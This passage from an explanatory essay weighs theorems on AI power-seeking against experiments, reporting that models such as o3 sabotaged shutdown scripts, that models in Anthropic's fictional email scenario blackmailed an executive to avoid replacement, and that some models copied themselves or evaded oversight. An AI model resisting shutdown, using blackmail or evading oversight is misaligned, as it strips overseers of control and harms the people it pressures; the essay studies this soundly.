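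Tarsney concludes that power-seeking may be hard to predict in a world with many competing agents, where attempts to dominate are risky and nobody can get close to absolute power. More power for one agent also doesn't always mean less for others. For example, if several friends are ordering a pizza and each would give way to anyone who insisted, each has complete power over the toppings.

Tarsney's results do not fully answer Thorstad, since they still concern agents with random goals, and Tarsney does not claim that real systems will have such goals. The theorem's probability of power-seeking therefore applies only to a random agent. A defender can argue that even a 50% chance that the first superhuman agent would seek power is reason enough for concern, but to get that figure from the theorem, they must explain why the agent's goals should resemble a random draw.

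### Tests of shutdown avoidance

In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research gave language models simple math problems to solve on a computer they could control. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut the machine down. When its instructions didn't mention shutdown, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs, for example by rewriting it. When it was told to allow the shutdown, it sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs.

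How often models interfered with shutdown varied greatly between models and prompts. Most of the models Palisade tested rarely or never interfered when told to allow the shutdown, but in a larger series of tests the rate reached 97% in some cases. Models tended to resist more when the prompt added that they would never run again. They also followed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their most important instructions, and this is hard to explain with any theory of the models' goals.

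Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about whether to prioritize finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown. When they repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro and stated explicitly that shutdown took priority, the sabotage stopped. The same wording also stopped it in o3 and o4-mini. When they told Gemini to shut itself down in the middle of a task, it always complied. Palisade later reported that a few models, including Grok 4, still sometimes resisted under clearer instructions.

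In a more dramatic conflict, Anthropic gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email, where they could discover that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Several models usually threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive dropped the plan, at rates as high as 96%. Direct instructions not to do such things reduced the rate substantially but did not eliminate it. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then sent the threat, which weakens Thorstad's argument from moral understanding. However, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive far more often when it said it believed the situation was real than when it said it was probably a test, so the artificial scenario affected the results.

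There is less evidence on other convergent goals. Yufei He and colleagues gave language models tasks, such as making money, in which copying themselves or evading oversight might help. Models trained mainly by reinforcement learning did these things more often than models trained mainly on human feedback. This fits Turner and Tadepalli's prediction, but the two groups also differed in other ways.

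These experiments confirm that some trained systems avoid shutdown, as one would expect from the theorems, but they are weak evidence for the counting argument. Instructing o3 to allow shutdown cut its rate of sabotage by a factor of eleven, even though the number of states it could reach by staying on was the same. A defender of the theorems could reasonably say that the instruction changed the model's goal, but then how often models avoid shutdown depends on which goals people give them, and the theorems don't predict those goals.

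A simpler explanation is that developers reward models for completing tasks. During training, a model that works around a broken file or a missing permission solves more problems and receives more reward, so it may learn to treat a shutdown script as another obstacle. This is still instrumental convergence in the ordinary sense, because the model stays on to finish its work. But this explanation requires only one goal, which developers trained on purpose, and no claim about most possible goals. It also explains why stating priorities clearly had such a large effect, and why Gemini shut itself down when it was simply told to.

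In one version of Anthropic's experiment, the replacement model would pursue the same goal as the original, so the original did not need to survive for the goal to succeed. Some models resorted to blackmail anyway, so task completion does not fully explain the behavior. Without any appeal to counting reward functions, the models may have placed some value on their own survival, or they may have been continuing a familiar kind of story about a threatened machine.

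Turner has suggested testing this more directly by training agents in the same simulated environment with many different reward functions and seeing how easily changing the rewards redirects them. If agents trained on rearranged rewards avoided shutdown about as often as the theorem predicts, that would be good evidence that the result extends from optimal policies to trained ones. Tests on finished language models can't provide this evidence, because each model comes from one training process with rewards that its developers chose.
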